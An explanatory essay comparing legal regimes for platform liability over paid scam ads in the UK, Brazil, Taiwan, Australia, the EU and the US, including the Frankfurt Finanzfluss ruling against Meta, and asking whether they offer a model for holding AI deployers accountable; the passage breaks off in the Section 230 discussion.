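# Does legal liability for paid scam ads offer a model for holding AI deployers accountable?

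## Scam ads, platforms and AI deployers: the basics

A scam ad is an advertisement that a fraudster pays an online platform to show, hoping to get money or personal details from the people who see it. A platform here means a social network, search engine or marketplace that shows its users' content and also sells ads. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, lists common types in its *Fraudulent Advertising Codes Consultation* (2026), including ads for bogus investments, ads for miracle medicines, and ads from fake insurers who buy the top search result to target people trying to make a claim.

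Platforms in the United States and the European Union have long had legal protection from liability for what their users post. Scam ads test that protection because the platform is paid under a contract to run them. Taiwan and Singapore now require platforms to verify advertisers' identities. The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires the largest social networks and search engines to run proportionate systems to keep fraudulent paid ads away from users, though Ofcom is still writing the code detailing this duty and plans to finish by mid-2027. In October 2026, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, over scams, according to *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (Stanciuc, 2026). Lawmakers face a related question about how to hold businesses accountable when they deploy generative AI for public use, and the rules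 for scam ads are one possible model.

### From account to screen

Most ads on Meta's platforms require only a user account, according to Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters, whose Pulitzer-winning 2025 stories on Meta drew largely on internal company documents and are on the Pulitzer Prizes site. Opening an account takes an email address or phone number, plus a name and birthdate that the advertiser supplies. Where Meta does not check those details, a ban does little by itself, since the same person can sign up again under another name.

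Many advertisers never deal with the platform, because an agency buys their ads for them. In China, where the government blocks Facebook and Instagram but lets companies advertise abroad, Meta sells most of its ads through 11 large agencies and pays them a commission of roughly 10%. These agencies may share their accounts with smaller ones, which bring in advertisers whom neither Meta nor the large agency deals with directly. When Meta's automated systems flag an ad, they often take it down at once, but an ad bought through a top agency stays up until an employee reviews it, which can take days or never happen.

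Next the advertiser submits the ad, including its pictures or video, text, link, budget and choice of countries. Automated tools do most of the checking, according to Meta's *Introduction to the Advertising Standards*. They start before the ad runs, usually finish within 24 hours, and may look at the images, wording, targeting and the page behind the link. Meta can review an ad again once it is live, and it warns that the process may miss violations. Google's review also starts automatically and takes no more than one business day for most ads, according to its help page *About the ad review process*. Fraudsters prepare for these reviews. Propellerfish, a consultancy Meta hired to study its Chinese business, found technology firms selling tools that disguise fraudulent ads as innocuous ones, and fraudsters using AI to forge documents in case Meta asked for any.

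Horwitz tried this route himself in November 2025. He made ads asking people whether they wanted a weekly return of 10%, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. He told the agencies that he did not intend to follow Meta's rules, and they still sold him accounts for $30 or less each in cryptocurrency. The ads began to go live within 20 minutes of his publishing them. Over a week they appeared in the feeds of more than 20,000 people and drew over three dozen enquiries, including one from a man in North Carolina who had been up all night looking for work. Horwitz told everyone who wrote that he was a reporter. His test can't show how often such ads get through, because he had a budget of only about $300 and deliberately chose protected agency accounts.

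When a user opens Facebook or Instagram, Meta runs an instant auction among approved ads. The highest bidder does not always win, because Meta combines the bid with the ad's quality and the likelihood that this user will engage with it, as The Keyword explains in *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram*. Before the bidding, Meta's systems also estimate how likely the advertiser is to be a fraudster. Likely fraudsters who fall short of the threshold for a ban have to pay more to win, which Meta says makes them less competitive. Meta staff noted that people who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them, because the system tries to match ads to users' interests. Search engines run their auctions on keywords instead, and the advertiser typically pays when someone clicks.

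Some platforms handle every step of ad placement themselves, so they know which account placed an ad and can inspect it before it goes live. Others fill part of their space through the open-display market, where a string of outside firms buy and sell ad slots automatically. Ofcom points out that for those slots the platform may not be able to tell who the advertiser is or what is about to appear, although it still chooses its intermediaries and can give them lists of what to block. Under British law, what Ofcom can reasonably expect of a platform depends partly on how much control the platform has over ad placement.

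The advertiser pays the platform, directly or through the agency, and the victim pays the fraudster, often several steps after seeing the ad. In one case that US prosecutors described in March 2025, ads on Facebook and Instagram led to WhatsApp groups, where people in China posing as American investment advisers steered members into buying a stock at vastly inflated prices. The FBI seized $214 million. In Britain the last step is often an "authorised push payment", in which a deceived customer tells the bank to send money to an account that a criminal controls. The bank sees a transfer that its own customer requested, but the platform that showed the ad normally doesn't see the payment.

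A shop that cheats its customers faces chargebacks, the fees that payment processors apply when a buyer disputes a purchase. A platform that runs a scam ad faces a chargeback only if the advertiser disputes the bill for the ad. Ofcom accepts that platforms have some reason to act against scam ads, since users and honest advertisers may lose trust in the platforms. But it judges this incentive too weak, because the people misled by the ads bear the losses, while fewer scam ads generally means fewer ads and less revenue.

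### The scale of the problem

The most detailed public numbers are Meta's internal estimates, which cover only Meta. In a December 2024 document reported by Reuters, staff estimated that the company showed its users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud. A presentation from the same month included an estimate of 22 billion unpaid scam attempts a day. These "organic" attempts, as Meta calls them, include fraudulent classified ads on Facebook Marketplace, hoax dating profiles and quack cures in groups for cancer patients.

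Paid ads thus accounted for roughly two fifths of the combined total, so a law that covers only paid ads misses the larger part. Unpaid scams can harm a victim just as much. In late 2024 somebody hijacked the Facebook account of a Canadian air force recruiter and used it to promote a cryptocurrency scheme to her friends. One of them, a former army officer, lost C$40,000. She estimates that Meta received more than 100 reports before it took the account down.

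Late in 2024 Meta projected that 10.1% of that year's revenue, about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. That category includes illegal casinos and banned medical products as well as fraud. Higher-risk scam ads alone brought in about $7 billion a year, some 4% of Meta's 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive". He said that it included many legitimate ads and that the company later arrived at a lower number. He declined to give that number, so outsiders can't tell how far it is from 10.1%. PPC Land put Meta's 2025 advertising revenue at $196.2 billion, so a difference of one percentage point would be worth nearly $2 billion.

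Stone also said in November 2025 that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% over 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content that year. The drop is some evidence of progress, but reports are a poor gauge of fraud and would also fall if scams became more convincing. In research that Ofcom cites, only 43% of UK adults who realised they had been scammed by a paid ad reported it to anyone. About a fifth took between a few days and more than a month to realise, by which time the ad is hard to find again.

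Ofcom estimates that between 181,000 and 202,000 people in the UK lose money to fraudulent paid ads each year, and says this estimate is conservative. In May 2025 Meta's safety staff estimated that one in three successful US scams involved a Meta platform, but Reuters did not report what share of those scams involved paid ads.

### Fines, damages and lost immunity

Three kinds of legal responsibility come up again and again in this area, and it is easy to run them together.

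A regulator's fine punishes the breach of a duty, whether or not anyone lost money. The fine goes to the state, so it does not compensate victims. Taiwan fined Meta about $590,000 in 2025 for four violations of its anti-fraud rules. What counts as a breach depends on how the legislature wrote the duty. The UK requires platforms to run proportionate systems, so a single scam ad that gets past a decent system may not be a breach.

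Damages go to the victim, who generally has to show a loss, some wrongdoing by the platform, and a link between the two. The link is hard to show with scam ads, since a chat group, a fake adviser and a bank transfer may all come between the ad and the missing money. Public authorities can also sue to recover consumers' money, so that victims don't each have to sue. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sued by California County Over ‘Scam’ Advertisements* (2026) describes one such case, in which Santa Clara County seeks civil penalties, restitution for money lost and a court order against Meta. Rhode Island wants penalties for each violation, refunds for consumers and the return of Meta's profits from the ads, Stanciuc reports. Returning profits takes away the company's gain regardless of how much victims lost, so it differs from both a fine and ordinary compensation.

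An immunity is a rule that blocks claims for damages before a court considers their merits. In the United States, courts applying Section 230, a 1996 provision, generally do not treat an online service as the publisher of content that others supply. The EU's version, the hosting exemption in Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, protects a neutral host from liability for illegal content that it does not know about or that it removes promptly. If a platform loses its immunity, a victim must still prove a case under ordinary law, for instance in negligence or consumer protection, and may fail. A regulator may also fine a platform for weak systems even when individual victims cannot sue.

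### Developers, deployers and the comparison

An AI developer is a company that builds a model, such as OpenAI, which trains the GPT models and sells access to them. EU law calls the developer the provider. An AI deployer is a business or public body that uses an AI system in its own work or offers it to its customers. For example, an airline might put a chatbot on its website to answer questions about refunds, using a model it rents from OpenAI. OpenAI decides how to train the model and which safeguards to build in, while the airline decides what the chatbot is for, what instructions and documents it gets, and whether any employee looks at its answers. The passenger deals only with the airline. One company can hold both roles, as Meta does when it runs chatbots on its own apps using models it built. A platform that gives advertisers an ad generation tool is a deployer as well as a seller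 of ads.

A platform earns money from ads that it could check, and when it does not check them, the people who believe the ads bear the loss. Similarly, an airline saves money on staff, or sells more tickets, by letting a chatbot answer customers. It could test the chatbot and sample its answers, and if it does not, a passenger who relies on a wrong answer about refunds loses money unless the law shifts the loss to the airline. If profit, the ability to check, and a loss that falls on someone else justify making platforms liable for scam ads, they seem to justify making deployers liable for what their systems tell the public. But the comparison may not hold fully. A scam ad comes from a criminal who wants to deceive, and checking an advertiser's identity helps to find that person. There is usually no such person behind a chatbot's wrong answer. An ad also waits at least minutes for review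 before it runs, whereas a chatbot composes its answer on the spot for one reader.

A platform passes on ads that other people write, or at least it did before ad generation tools, while the airline's chatbot produces the words itself. That seems to make the deployer's responsibility heavier, and perhaps puts the deployer outside immunities designed for other people's content. Reuters asked Evelyn Douek, who teaches at Stanford Law School and studies how technology companies regulate speech, about Meta's chatbot rules in August 2025. She said that legally "we don't have the answers yet," but that morally, ethically and technically, producing troubling material is clearly a different question from letting a user post it.

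## How laws draw the line between paid ads and user posts

By Meta's 2024 estimates, most scam attempts on its apps come through unpaid content, so a law that singles out paid ads needs a good reason. Lawmakers and courts can give five reasons: the platform has a contract with the advertiser, takes the advertiser's money, reviews the ad before it runs, chooses who sees it, and restricts less speech by refusing an ad than by deleting a post. Some of these reasons are much stronger than others, and some also apply to ordinary posts.

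### Testing the reasons

The advertising contract matters less than it seems to. Every user of a social network also accepts a contract, the terms of service, which lets the platform remove a post or close an account. Advertisers differ in that they buy the placement of a particular item. That gives the platform a chance to ask who they are before it runs the ad, and usually a payment method to trace afterwards. The contract does not directly help victims, who are not parties to it.

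Payment is a stronger reason for treating ads differently. Platforms also earn money from user posts by selling ads beside them, but they earn it whether or not the posts are honest, while the revenue from a scam ad comes directly from the fraudster. Ofcom thinks platforms may be keener to stop "ad fraud", the practice of faking clicks or views so that advertisers overpay, than to stop scam ads, because ad fraud hurts the customers who pay them. Competition does little to correct this, since Google and Meta hold most of the UK market for search and display ads. But payment only explains why a platform might ignore a scam, not whether it could have spotted it.

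Platforms normally hold an ad for review before anyone sees it, whereas a user post usually appears at once. One objection to basing liability on review is that machines do most of it, and a machine's approval of an ad is not the same as knowing that the ad is fraudulent. Another is that this could reward platforms that review nothing. Both objections are weaker if the law bases liability on the opportunity to review and lets the platform show that it used that opportunity properly.

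The weakest reason for a special rule on paid ads is that platforms choose who sees them, because platforms also choose who sees user posts. A recommendation feed picks posts for each person by predicting what will hold their attention, much as an ad auction does. If steering content towards people makes a platform responsible for it, the same rule should apply to recommended posts.

The free-speech argument for stricter rules on ads than on user posts is fairly good for fraud. An advertiser whose ad a platform refuses can still post the same message for free, whereas deleting a user's post removes the message itself. But a charity or new business with few followers may depend on paid reach, and a cautious platform will turn away some honest advertisers. The argument is also weaker for other kinds of unlawful content. Holding platforms liable for a paid ad that accuses a mayor of corruption,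 for example, could suppress legitimate criticism.

Platforms choose the audience for recommended user posts, just as they do for paid ads, but they profit from those posts only indirectly. Nobody buys the placement, and there is usually no pause before publication in which to check the post. The best case for treating paid ads more strictly is therefore that the platform both profits from the particular item and has a chance to check it first. This argument also applies to AI deployers better than one based on the advertising contract, since a deployer has no advertiser to contract with.

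### The British definition

Section 236 of the Online Safety Act 2023 sets two conditions for a "paid-for advertisement". The service provider must receive consideration (money or something else of value) for the ad, either directly from the advertiser or indirectly through another person. The ad's placement must also depend on systems or processes agreed by the parties to the advertising contract.

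The legal distinction does not depend on what an ad looks like, which makes it hard for the public to apply. In research for Ofcom, 80% of respondents felt confident that they could recognise the relevant kinds of ad once researchers had described them, but only 3% then classified all six examples correctly, and 52% got three or fewer right. People who lose money to a scam may not know whether they saw a paid ad or a user post, and so may not know which duty the platform owed.

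A paid ad counts as fraudulent if it amounts to an offence listed in section 40 of the Act. The list includes fraud by false representation, illegal promotion of financial products and misleading statements about financial markets. The list is closed, so it does not cover an ad that only breaches consumer law by being misleading.

Ofcom's *Legal framework* (2026) sets out platforms' duties on scam ads. Section 38 covers Category 1 services, the largest social networks, and section 39 covers Category 2A services, the largest search engines. Services in both categories have at least seven million monthly UK users. Their systems must aim to keep scam ads away from users, limit how long any that get through stay up, and remove them swiftly once the platform learns of them. For search engines, the duties extend to the page that opens when someone clicks the ad, but no further.

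Section 38 covers an ad only if it is not "regulated user-generated content", a condition that section 39 lacks. Under section 55, that term roughly means anything a user creates on, uploads to or shares on the service that other users may encounter. Scam posts by users are instead covered by the Act's separate duties on illegal content. Ofcom's codes for those duties are already in force, but its code for paid ads is still a draft.

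Woods and Antoniou (2026), in *Advertising and the Online Safety Act 2023*, point out that the Act leaves it unclear whether an advertiser is a "user". If so, the general duties on illegal content, which cover many crimes besides fraud, could apply to ads on social networks. They think the text allows this without weakening the protection against scam ads. But a literal reading risks weakening it, because an ad that counts as user content falls outside section 38, which covers scam ads. This uncertainty doesn't affect search engines, because the Act excludes paid ads from "search content". The general duties therefore never apply to search ads, and only fraud is covered. Woods and Antoniou criticise this difference because users of both kinds of service face equivalent harm.

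### Brazil's presumption and Taiwan's list

Brazil's rule for paid ads came from two cases that did not involve advertising. In one, somebody used a fake Facebook profile to insult people. In the other, users of the now-closed social network Orkut set up a group to mock a teacher. Both cases depended on Article 19 of Brazil's 2014 internet law, the Marco Civil, which made a platform liable for damages over users' content only if it had disobeyed a court order to remove that content.

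On 26 June 2025 the Supreme Federal Court (STF) held by eight votes to three that Article 19 was partly unconstitutional because it gave too little protection to fundamental rights and democracy. Platforms now generally risk liability if they leave unlawful content up after someone notifies them of it. For defamation and similar offences, liability still requires a court order, a rule the court kept to protect criticism.

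For paid ads and paid boosts, the court dropped the need for notice as well. The STF's *Responsabilidade de plataformas digitais por conteúdo de terceiros* (2025), its own summary of the case, explains that because the platform approves the advertising, the court presumes the platform knew the content was unlawful. To escape liability, the platform must prove that it acted diligently and within a reasonable time to take the content down. The same presumption applies to unlawful content that bots spread artificially, even though nobody pays the platform to spread it. Brazil therefore treats reach that somebody bought or faked differently from reach that a post gains through ordinary sharing and recommendation.

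Platforms and others filed 13 motions asking the court to clarify the ruling, and on 17 June 2026 it changed some of the wording. Baker McKenzie's *Brazil STF clarifies liability framework for application providers* explains that the "presumption of liability" became a "rebuttable presumption of fault". Some readers had taken the earlier phrase to mean that a platform could be liable without having done anything wrong. *Proposta consolidada Ministro Dias Toffoli*, the consolidated text by one of the two reporting justices, rules out strict liability throughout. A victim can therefore lose money to a scam ad and get nothing from a platform that proves its diligence. The court set no deadline for removal, so later cases will have to settle what a reasonable time is.

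The ruling is now final and applies from 5 August 2025, according to WILMap's *Supreme Court themes 533 and 987*, an entry in Stanford's database of platform liability laws. A presidential decree issued a month before the clarification, *Decreto nº 12.975, de 20 de maio de 2026* (2026), presumes the platform's "responsibility", which is closer to the court's old wording than to its new one. According to TozziniFreire's *Regulation of digital platforms expands providers' obligations* (2026), the decree took effect on 20 July 2026 and the country's data protection authority enforces it. Courts will presumably follow the STF's later text where the two differ.

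Taiwan's Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act, passed in July 2024, regulates "online advertising platform operators". According to Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms' Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*, these are businesses that place or distribute ads in return for payment and are the last online platform between the ad and the public. The Act covers only operators above a size threshold, and the government's first list, in September 2024, named Google, Meta, TikTok and LY Corporation, which runs the messaging app LINE. An operator that breaches its duties over suspected scam ads may have to compensate the people who believed them, jointly with whoever published and paid for the ads. These rules cover Facebook as a seller of ads, so they don't apply to a scam in a Facebook group.

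### Regimes that draw the line elsewhere

Australia's parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025. The government designates whole services, and their operators must then deal with scams on them, whether the scammer bought an ad, wrote a post or sent a message. The *Competition and Consumer (Scams Prevention Framework—Regulated Sectors) Designation 2026*, made in May, covers social media, instant messaging and internet search services. The framework also covers banks and telecoms companies, because it is meant to address every stage of a scam, from first contact to payment.

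Even so, the distinction between paid and unpaid content came back for search engines. In its consultation on the draft rules, the Australian Treasury (2025) said that it intended the code for digital platforms to cover paid search ads but not unpaid results. This makes sense on the reasoning above, because a website's owner needs no account with a search engine to appear in its unpaid results, so the search engine has no customer to check and no submission to review.

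It is too early to know whether the broader approach catches more fraud. The draft code for digital platforms came out in May 2026, according to HSF Kramer's *Stage 1 of the Scams Prevention Framework* (2026). The government made further rules in August, but most duties on the designated sectors start only on 31 March 2027, according to *BVI* (Pothapala, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a paper on verifying callers' identities.

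The EU's hosting exemption depends on whether the host is neutral and what it knows. Payment matters only as evidence on those two points.

| Regime | Content covered | Who is liable | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, Online Safety Act, sections 38 and 39 | Paid ads that amount to listed fraud offences; separate duties cover user posts | The largest social networks and search engines, to the regulator | Ofcom's code in draft, final version due by mid-2027 |
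| Brazil, Supreme Federal Court ruling | Unlawful content in paid ads and paid boosts, or spread artificially | Platforms, to victims, unless they prove diligence | Final; applies from 5 August 2025 |
| Taiwan, Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act | Paid ads that the public sees on the platform | Large ad-selling platforms, to the regulator and in some cases to victims | In force; advertiser identity duties since January 2025 |
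| Australia, Scams Prevention Framework | Scams on designated services, paid or unpaid; on search engines, paid ads only under the Treasury's plan | Social networks, messaging services, search engines, banks and telecoms companies | Services designated; most duties start 31 March 2027 |
| EU, hosting exemption | Illegal content that a host stores for others | Hosts that lose the exemption, if national law makes them liable | In force |

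### Four borderline cases

Suppose a fraudster writes a post about a fake investment fund and pays a large social network £200 to show it beyond his followers. Under section 236 the £200 is consideration and the boost is an agreed method of placement, so the post seems to count as a paid ad. But section 38 excludes user posts, and this began as one. Ofcom leaves platforms to make the first decision on how to classify boosted posts, and says the classification is likely to depend on the systems that place them. It distinguishes a user who writes a post and later pays to spread it from an advertiser who uses an ad account to build an ad that looks like a post.

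The fraudster's post is closer to user content, and another part of section 236 supports that reading. Content still counts as user-generated when an algorithm or automated tool provided by the platform displays it, and a boost button is arguably such a tool. If so, the platform does not come under the paid-ad duty when the fraudster pays £200 to reach more readers. Brazil avoids this problem because the court named paid boosts alongside ads. There, the platform has to act on an unpaid post only after someone notifies it, but if the fraudster pays to boost the post, the court presumes the platform is at fault.

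If a seller of fake medicine pays an influencer to praise the product in a video, the video is not a paid ad under British law, because the platform receives nothing for it. Ofcom gives influencer posts as an example of advertising that falls outside the definition. The duties on illegal content still apply if the video amounts to an offence. The Advertising Standards Authority, the industry's self-regulator, requires influencers to label such posts but cannot fine them. Among accounts it had monitored before, labelling rose from 35% in 2021 to 49% in 2024. It changed its method in between, so the real improvement may be smaller or larger.

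The answer might change if the platform took a share of the payment, for example by running a service that matches brands with influencers, because the Act counts indirect consideration. A court could still treat that share as payment for the introduction rather than for the ad. In Brazil the presumption probably doesn't apply to the influencer's video, because the platform neither sold nor approved it as an ad. But the May 2026 decree treats advertising as misleading if users cannot clearly identify it as advertising. If a consumer protection authority notifies the platform of an unlabelled video, the platform must take it down.

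British law is clearer on a free marketplace listing for a car that doesn't exist. The listing counts as a user post because the seller pays nothing for it. Some marketplaces charge a commission on each sale, but that is arguably a payment for the sale, and a fraudster who takes the buyer's money by bank transfer never pays it. If he pays to promote the listing, it raises the same difficulty as a boosted post. The Brazilian court ruled that the country's consumer protection code governs marketplaces' liability, whether or not the seller paid for the listing. It did not define a marketplace, so it is unclear how the rule applies to a buying and selling section inside a social network. Australia's draft designation left out online marketplaces and dating apps, according to *Australian Scam Prevention Framework*, an analysis by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance.

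An ad that reaches the platform through an outside ad exchange is a paid ad in Britain, because the platform's payment may come "indirectly from another person". The platform's duties, however, depend partly on how much control it has over placement. A platform could therefore reduce its duties by handing its ad sales to others, although Ofcom found that intermediaries bring in only a small share of ad revenue at some of the large services it questioned. The Brazilian presumption has no exception for such ads, even though it rests on the platform having approved the ad, which is a poor description of what happens when an outside exchange chooses it. Taiwan's definition was written to cover this case, and makes the last platform before the public responsible even when an ad network delivers the ad. That platform must check that the ad carries the required information about who is behind it.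 This closes the loophole, but the platform has to get the information from intermediaries that may not share it.

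## When a platform loses its immunity for an ad

Someone who loses money to a scam ad in Brazil starts with a presumption that the platform is at fault. In the EU and the United States, the victim must first overcome the platform's general immunity. Lawmakers wrote both immunities mainly for content that users post, but courts also apply them to paid ads, so most lawsuits depend on whether the platform did something to lose its protection.

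### How the two defences work

| | EU hosting exemption | Section 230 |
|---|---|---|
| What the platform must show | It stores the content for someone else and is neutral, with neither knowledge of the content nor control over it | It runs an online service, someone else supplied the content, and the claim treats the platform as the content's publisher |
| Effect of a report | The platform must act promptly or lose the exemption | None by itself |
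| What else defeats the defence | Knowledge gained in another way, or control | Helping to create what makes the content unlawful |
| Claims outside the defence | Court orders to stop a specific infringement; data protection claims | Claims based on a separate duty, such as a promise; federal crimes; intellectual property |

The two systems differ most in what happens after somebody reports an ad. A European platform that receives a clear report has to remove the ad promptly, a rule known as notice and takedown. In the United States, the leading case began in 1995, when someone posted an ad on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing and gave Kenneth Zeran's phone number for orders. Zeran, who had nothing to do with the shirts, received death threats and complained to AOL several times. A federal appeals court ruled against him in 1997, reasoning that a service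 facing liability after every complaint would tend to delete whatever anyone complained about.

A platform does not lose either defence just because it was paid for an ad. The EU's Court of Justice ruled this way on the hosting exemption in 2010, in a case about Google search ads that led to sellers of imitation Louis Vuitton goods. The judges noted that Google set the order of the ads, partly by what advertisers paid, but still left the French courts to decide whether Google was neutral. They said any part Google played in writing the ads would be relevant to that decision.

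A platform that loses its immunity can still dispute fault, causation and whether the content was illegal, as the law firm Matheson points out in *CJEU clarifies the limits of the hosting safe harbour for online platforms*. Much also depends on who is suing. In Germany, a person whose name or trademark appears in a fake ad can enforce their own rights. Someone who believed the ad and lost money usually has to show that the platform broke a law meant to protect people like them or did wrong on purpose, because carelessness alone isn't enough.

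### Three rulings on the hosting exemption

In three cases between December 2025 and July 2026, the Court of Justice made the exemption much harder to rely on. None of them involved a scam ad on a social network.

In the earliest case, an unknown person posted a listing on a Romanian marketplace run by Russmedia that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photos and phone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, which would normally satisfy notice and takedown, but other websites had already copied it. On 2 December 2025 the court held that Russmedia could not use the exemption against a claim under data protection law. It treated the company and the person who posted the listing as jointly responsible for the woman's data, partly because Russmedia published listings for its own commercial benefit, according to an analysis by the German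 law firm Loschelder (2026). Jointly responsible parties do not have to share responsibility equally.

The ruling requires marketplaces to identify listings that contain sensitive data, such as details of someone's sex life, before publishing them. They must also check that the person posting is the person described or has that person's consent. An investment scam that uses a banker's image contains personal data, but generally not sensitive data, so it is unclear how much checking the ruling requires for such ads.

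The next ruling, on 16 June 2026, concerned the exemption itself. Coyote System runs a French navigation app that passes on drivers' warnings about roadside checks. France had banned services from relaying some of these warnings, and Coyote argued that it was a neutral host. The court answered that a host must neither know about the information nor control it. According to the press release, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Member States may require age verification for users of pornographic websites* (2026), a provider exercises control when it uses an algorithm to determine whether, how and in what order of priority information goes out. A provider that exercises control loses the exemption even if it knows nothing about the particular message.

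EU law also bars governments from requiring hosts to monitor everything they store. Coyote cited this ban, but according to Matheson, the court held that it protects only providers that are still neutral. Even a neutral host may have to block illegal content if a court or government has defined that content narrowly enough for software to find. The law firm Osborne Clarke also draws this conclusion from the case.

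Lawyers disagree about how far the Coyote ruling goes. Linklaters' *The end of the hosting defence as we know it* concludes that the court has largely removed the defence. Matheson reads the ruling more narrowly, because the judges cited with approval their 2021 decision that YouTube could recommend videos to users and remain a host. RPC's *The hosting defence* draws the line between sorting content to make it easier to find and ranking it in the provider's own interest. The choice between these readings matters a great deal for user posts, since a feed does some of both. It probably matters less for paid ads, because an auction that weighs an advertiser's bid against the chance of a click is hard to describe as mere indexing.

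On 16 July 2026 the court decided a case about a platform's knowledge rather than its control. AGCOM, Italy's communications regulator, had fined Google over YouTube videos that promoted gambling, which Italian law forbids. Five creators had posted the videos as members of YouTube's partner programme, through which Google shares advertising revenue with them. Before accepting a creator, Google reviewed the channel's main theme, its most viewed and newest videos, and its metadata. The court held that this review gave Google knowledge of the channel's essential content, so it could not claim to be a neutral host.

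This reasoning could apply to ads, since platforms review an ad's text, images and linked page before running it. That is at least as close a look as Google took at the five channels. But under Article 7 of the Digital Services Act, a platform does not lose the exemption solely because it looks for illegal content in good faith. Ad review doesn't fit neatly under either this reasoning or Article 7, because it is both a search for fraud and a step in selling the ad. If courts treated it only as a source of knowledge about illegal content, platforms would have a perverse incentive to review nothing.

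### Finanzfluss against Meta

On 16 September 2026, the Regional Court in Frankfurt applied the Coyote ruling to scam ads. The claimants were Finanzfluss, a German company that explains personal finance online and has 1.65 million YouTube subscribers, and its founder Thomas Kehl. Finanzfluss doesn't advertise, so any ad under its name is fake.

From 2024, fraudsters used the company's logo and Kehl's name and photos in user posts and paid ads on Facebook and Instagram. In *Es ist nicht mehr diese plumpe Masche von früher*, Scheibchen (2026) interviewed Kehl about how the fraudsters worked. They built up accounts over several weeks, spending heavily on advertising to increase their reach, then released large numbers of ads on a single day. The ads drew people into WhatsApp groups that promoted fake investments. One man who lost about €50,000 wrote angrily to Kehl on LinkedIn, blaming his stock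 tips. Kehl replied that he never gives any, and the man sent him screenshots of WhatsApp chats with a "Thomas Kehl".

Finanzfluss reported more than 1,000 ads from over 300 accounts. About 256 of these reports came between 29 July and 28 August 2024, according to the German lawyer Pfitzer (2026) in *Meta haftet für Fake-Profile*. Finanzfluss also uploaded reference images to Meta's reporting tool, and on 1 October 2024 its lawyers wrote to Meta describing the features by which anyone could recognise a fake. Baneke, Wolters and Ciusca (2026), in *Meta, Scam Ads and the Shrinking Scope of the Hosting Exemption*, add that one employee had to work full time finding and reporting the fakes. Meta removed what Finanzfluss reported, but in some cases only after 62 days, and new versions kept appearing.

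After talks with Meta failed, Finanzfluss and Kehl sued in summer 2025, relying on trademark law and on Kehl's right to control the use of his name and image. Meta answered that it was a neutral service storing other people's content.

The court rejected this defence because Meta decides which ads people see. Its automated auction determines which ads each user gets and in what order, and Meta runs the auction in its own interest, to earn advertising revenue. The court reasoned the same way about ordinary posts, since Meta uses algorithms to select what appears in users' feeds to keep them engaged. It therefore didn't matter whether Meta knew about a particular fake. The judges contrasted Meta with services that show posts chronologically, as Mastodon and Bluesky do in their basic form. They wrote that a platform can choose whether to rank content in its own interest, and that if it does,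 it takes on responsibility for what it shows.

Under German law, someone who only contributes to an infringement can be ordered to stop but doesn't owe damages. The court took the big step of treating Meta, which ran the ad auction, as a direct infringer of the trademark rather than a contributor.

The court also explained why Meta would lose even if the exemption applied. The reports, reference images and lawyers' letter described the fakes so precisely that Meta could have found them automatically, and 14 or 20 days was too long to leave such obvious cases online. Meta had to show when it learned of each fake and what it did next. The judges also followed a Munich appeal court's decision of January 2026 and extended the duty to near-copies, such as a fake profile that returns with a digit added to its name, so Finanzfluss doesn't have to report each one again. A stay-down duty requires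 a platform to keep out copies of content that someone has already reported. Frankfurt's own appeal court had imposed one on Meta in March 2025, over fake ads that used the face of the doctor and television presenter Eckart von Hirschhausen.

Meta must stop spreading the fakes and near-copies of them. It must tell the claimants how far the fakes reached and how much it earned from them. It also owes damages in an amount not yet set, plus a separate payment to Kehl. Wannenmacher (2026), in *Meta haftet für Fake-Werbung*, notes that if Meta disobeys the order, the court can impose a penalty, which media reports put at up to €250,000. The claimants lost their copyright claim because they did not hold exclusive rights to the images. If Meta has to disclose its earnings, the figure will be one of the few on scam ads to come from a court order rather than a leak.

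The people who lost their savings got nothing from this judgment because they weren't parties to it. They could cite its reasoning on the exemption, but they don't own a trademark or the rights to Kehl's image, so they would need another legal basis for their claims. The man who lost €50,000 would also have to connect an ad that Meta ranked to a conversation with an impostor on WhatsApp.

The judgment was not final when the court announced it. In ZDFheute's *Meta haftet für Fake-Werbung auf Instagram und Facebook* (2026), a Meta spokesman said the company disagreed with the ruling and was reviewing its next steps. He said Meta had removed more than 159 million scam ads the previous year, 92% of them before anyone reported them. An appeal would go to the Frankfurt appeal court that decided the von Hirschhausen case.

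### Ranking or fraud?

Johnson (2026) argues in *European Courts Set a Dangerous Precedent for Platform Liability* that the Frankfurt court punished Meta for the wrong thing. She writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington. Platforms rank content automatically, without anyone reading each item, so she argues that treating ranking as evidence of knowledge would in effect require a platform to know about everything it shows. In her view, this would leave the fraudsters unpunished and give platforms a reason to stop using algorithms. People would then see irrelevant ads, and small businesses and charities would lose a cheap way to reach the right audience.

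However, a platform can lose the exemption through either knowledge or control, and the court relied on control. It did not treat ranking as evidence of knowledge. Johnson's practical worry still holds, because a platform that loses the exemption through control faces claims over ads it has never noticed. Her claim that the ruling punishes ranking is weaker, because the order covers only the fake ads and their near-copies, and Meta may still rank every honest ad on its services.

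The court's second ground also answers much of the objection. Johnson wants to keep liability tied to knowledge, but Meta had hundreds of precise reports and still took weeks to act, so Meta would probably have lost under her rule too. Her point that the law should go after fraudsters is fair, but Kehl says the advertisers he could trace were often shell companies in Asia, which a German claimant has little hope of suing.

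A better objection is that ranking has little to do with how careful a platform is. Platforms that screen ads well and platforms that barely screen them both run auctions, so both lose the exemption. Whether care matters then depends on the ordinary law of fault. The ruling also removes the distinction between paid ads and user posts, because Meta ranks both. Pfitzer welcomes the outcome but accepts that the ruling, taken to its conclusion, would remove the exemption from nearly every large platform with an algorithmic feed. He adds that the Coyote case concerned a navigation service, so a higher court could still decide that social networks are different.

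### Section 230 and "material contribution"

To decide whether a platform is immune for an ad, American courts mostly look at who made the content. Section 230 defines a provider of content as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it, so a platform that helps create an ad can lose its immunity.

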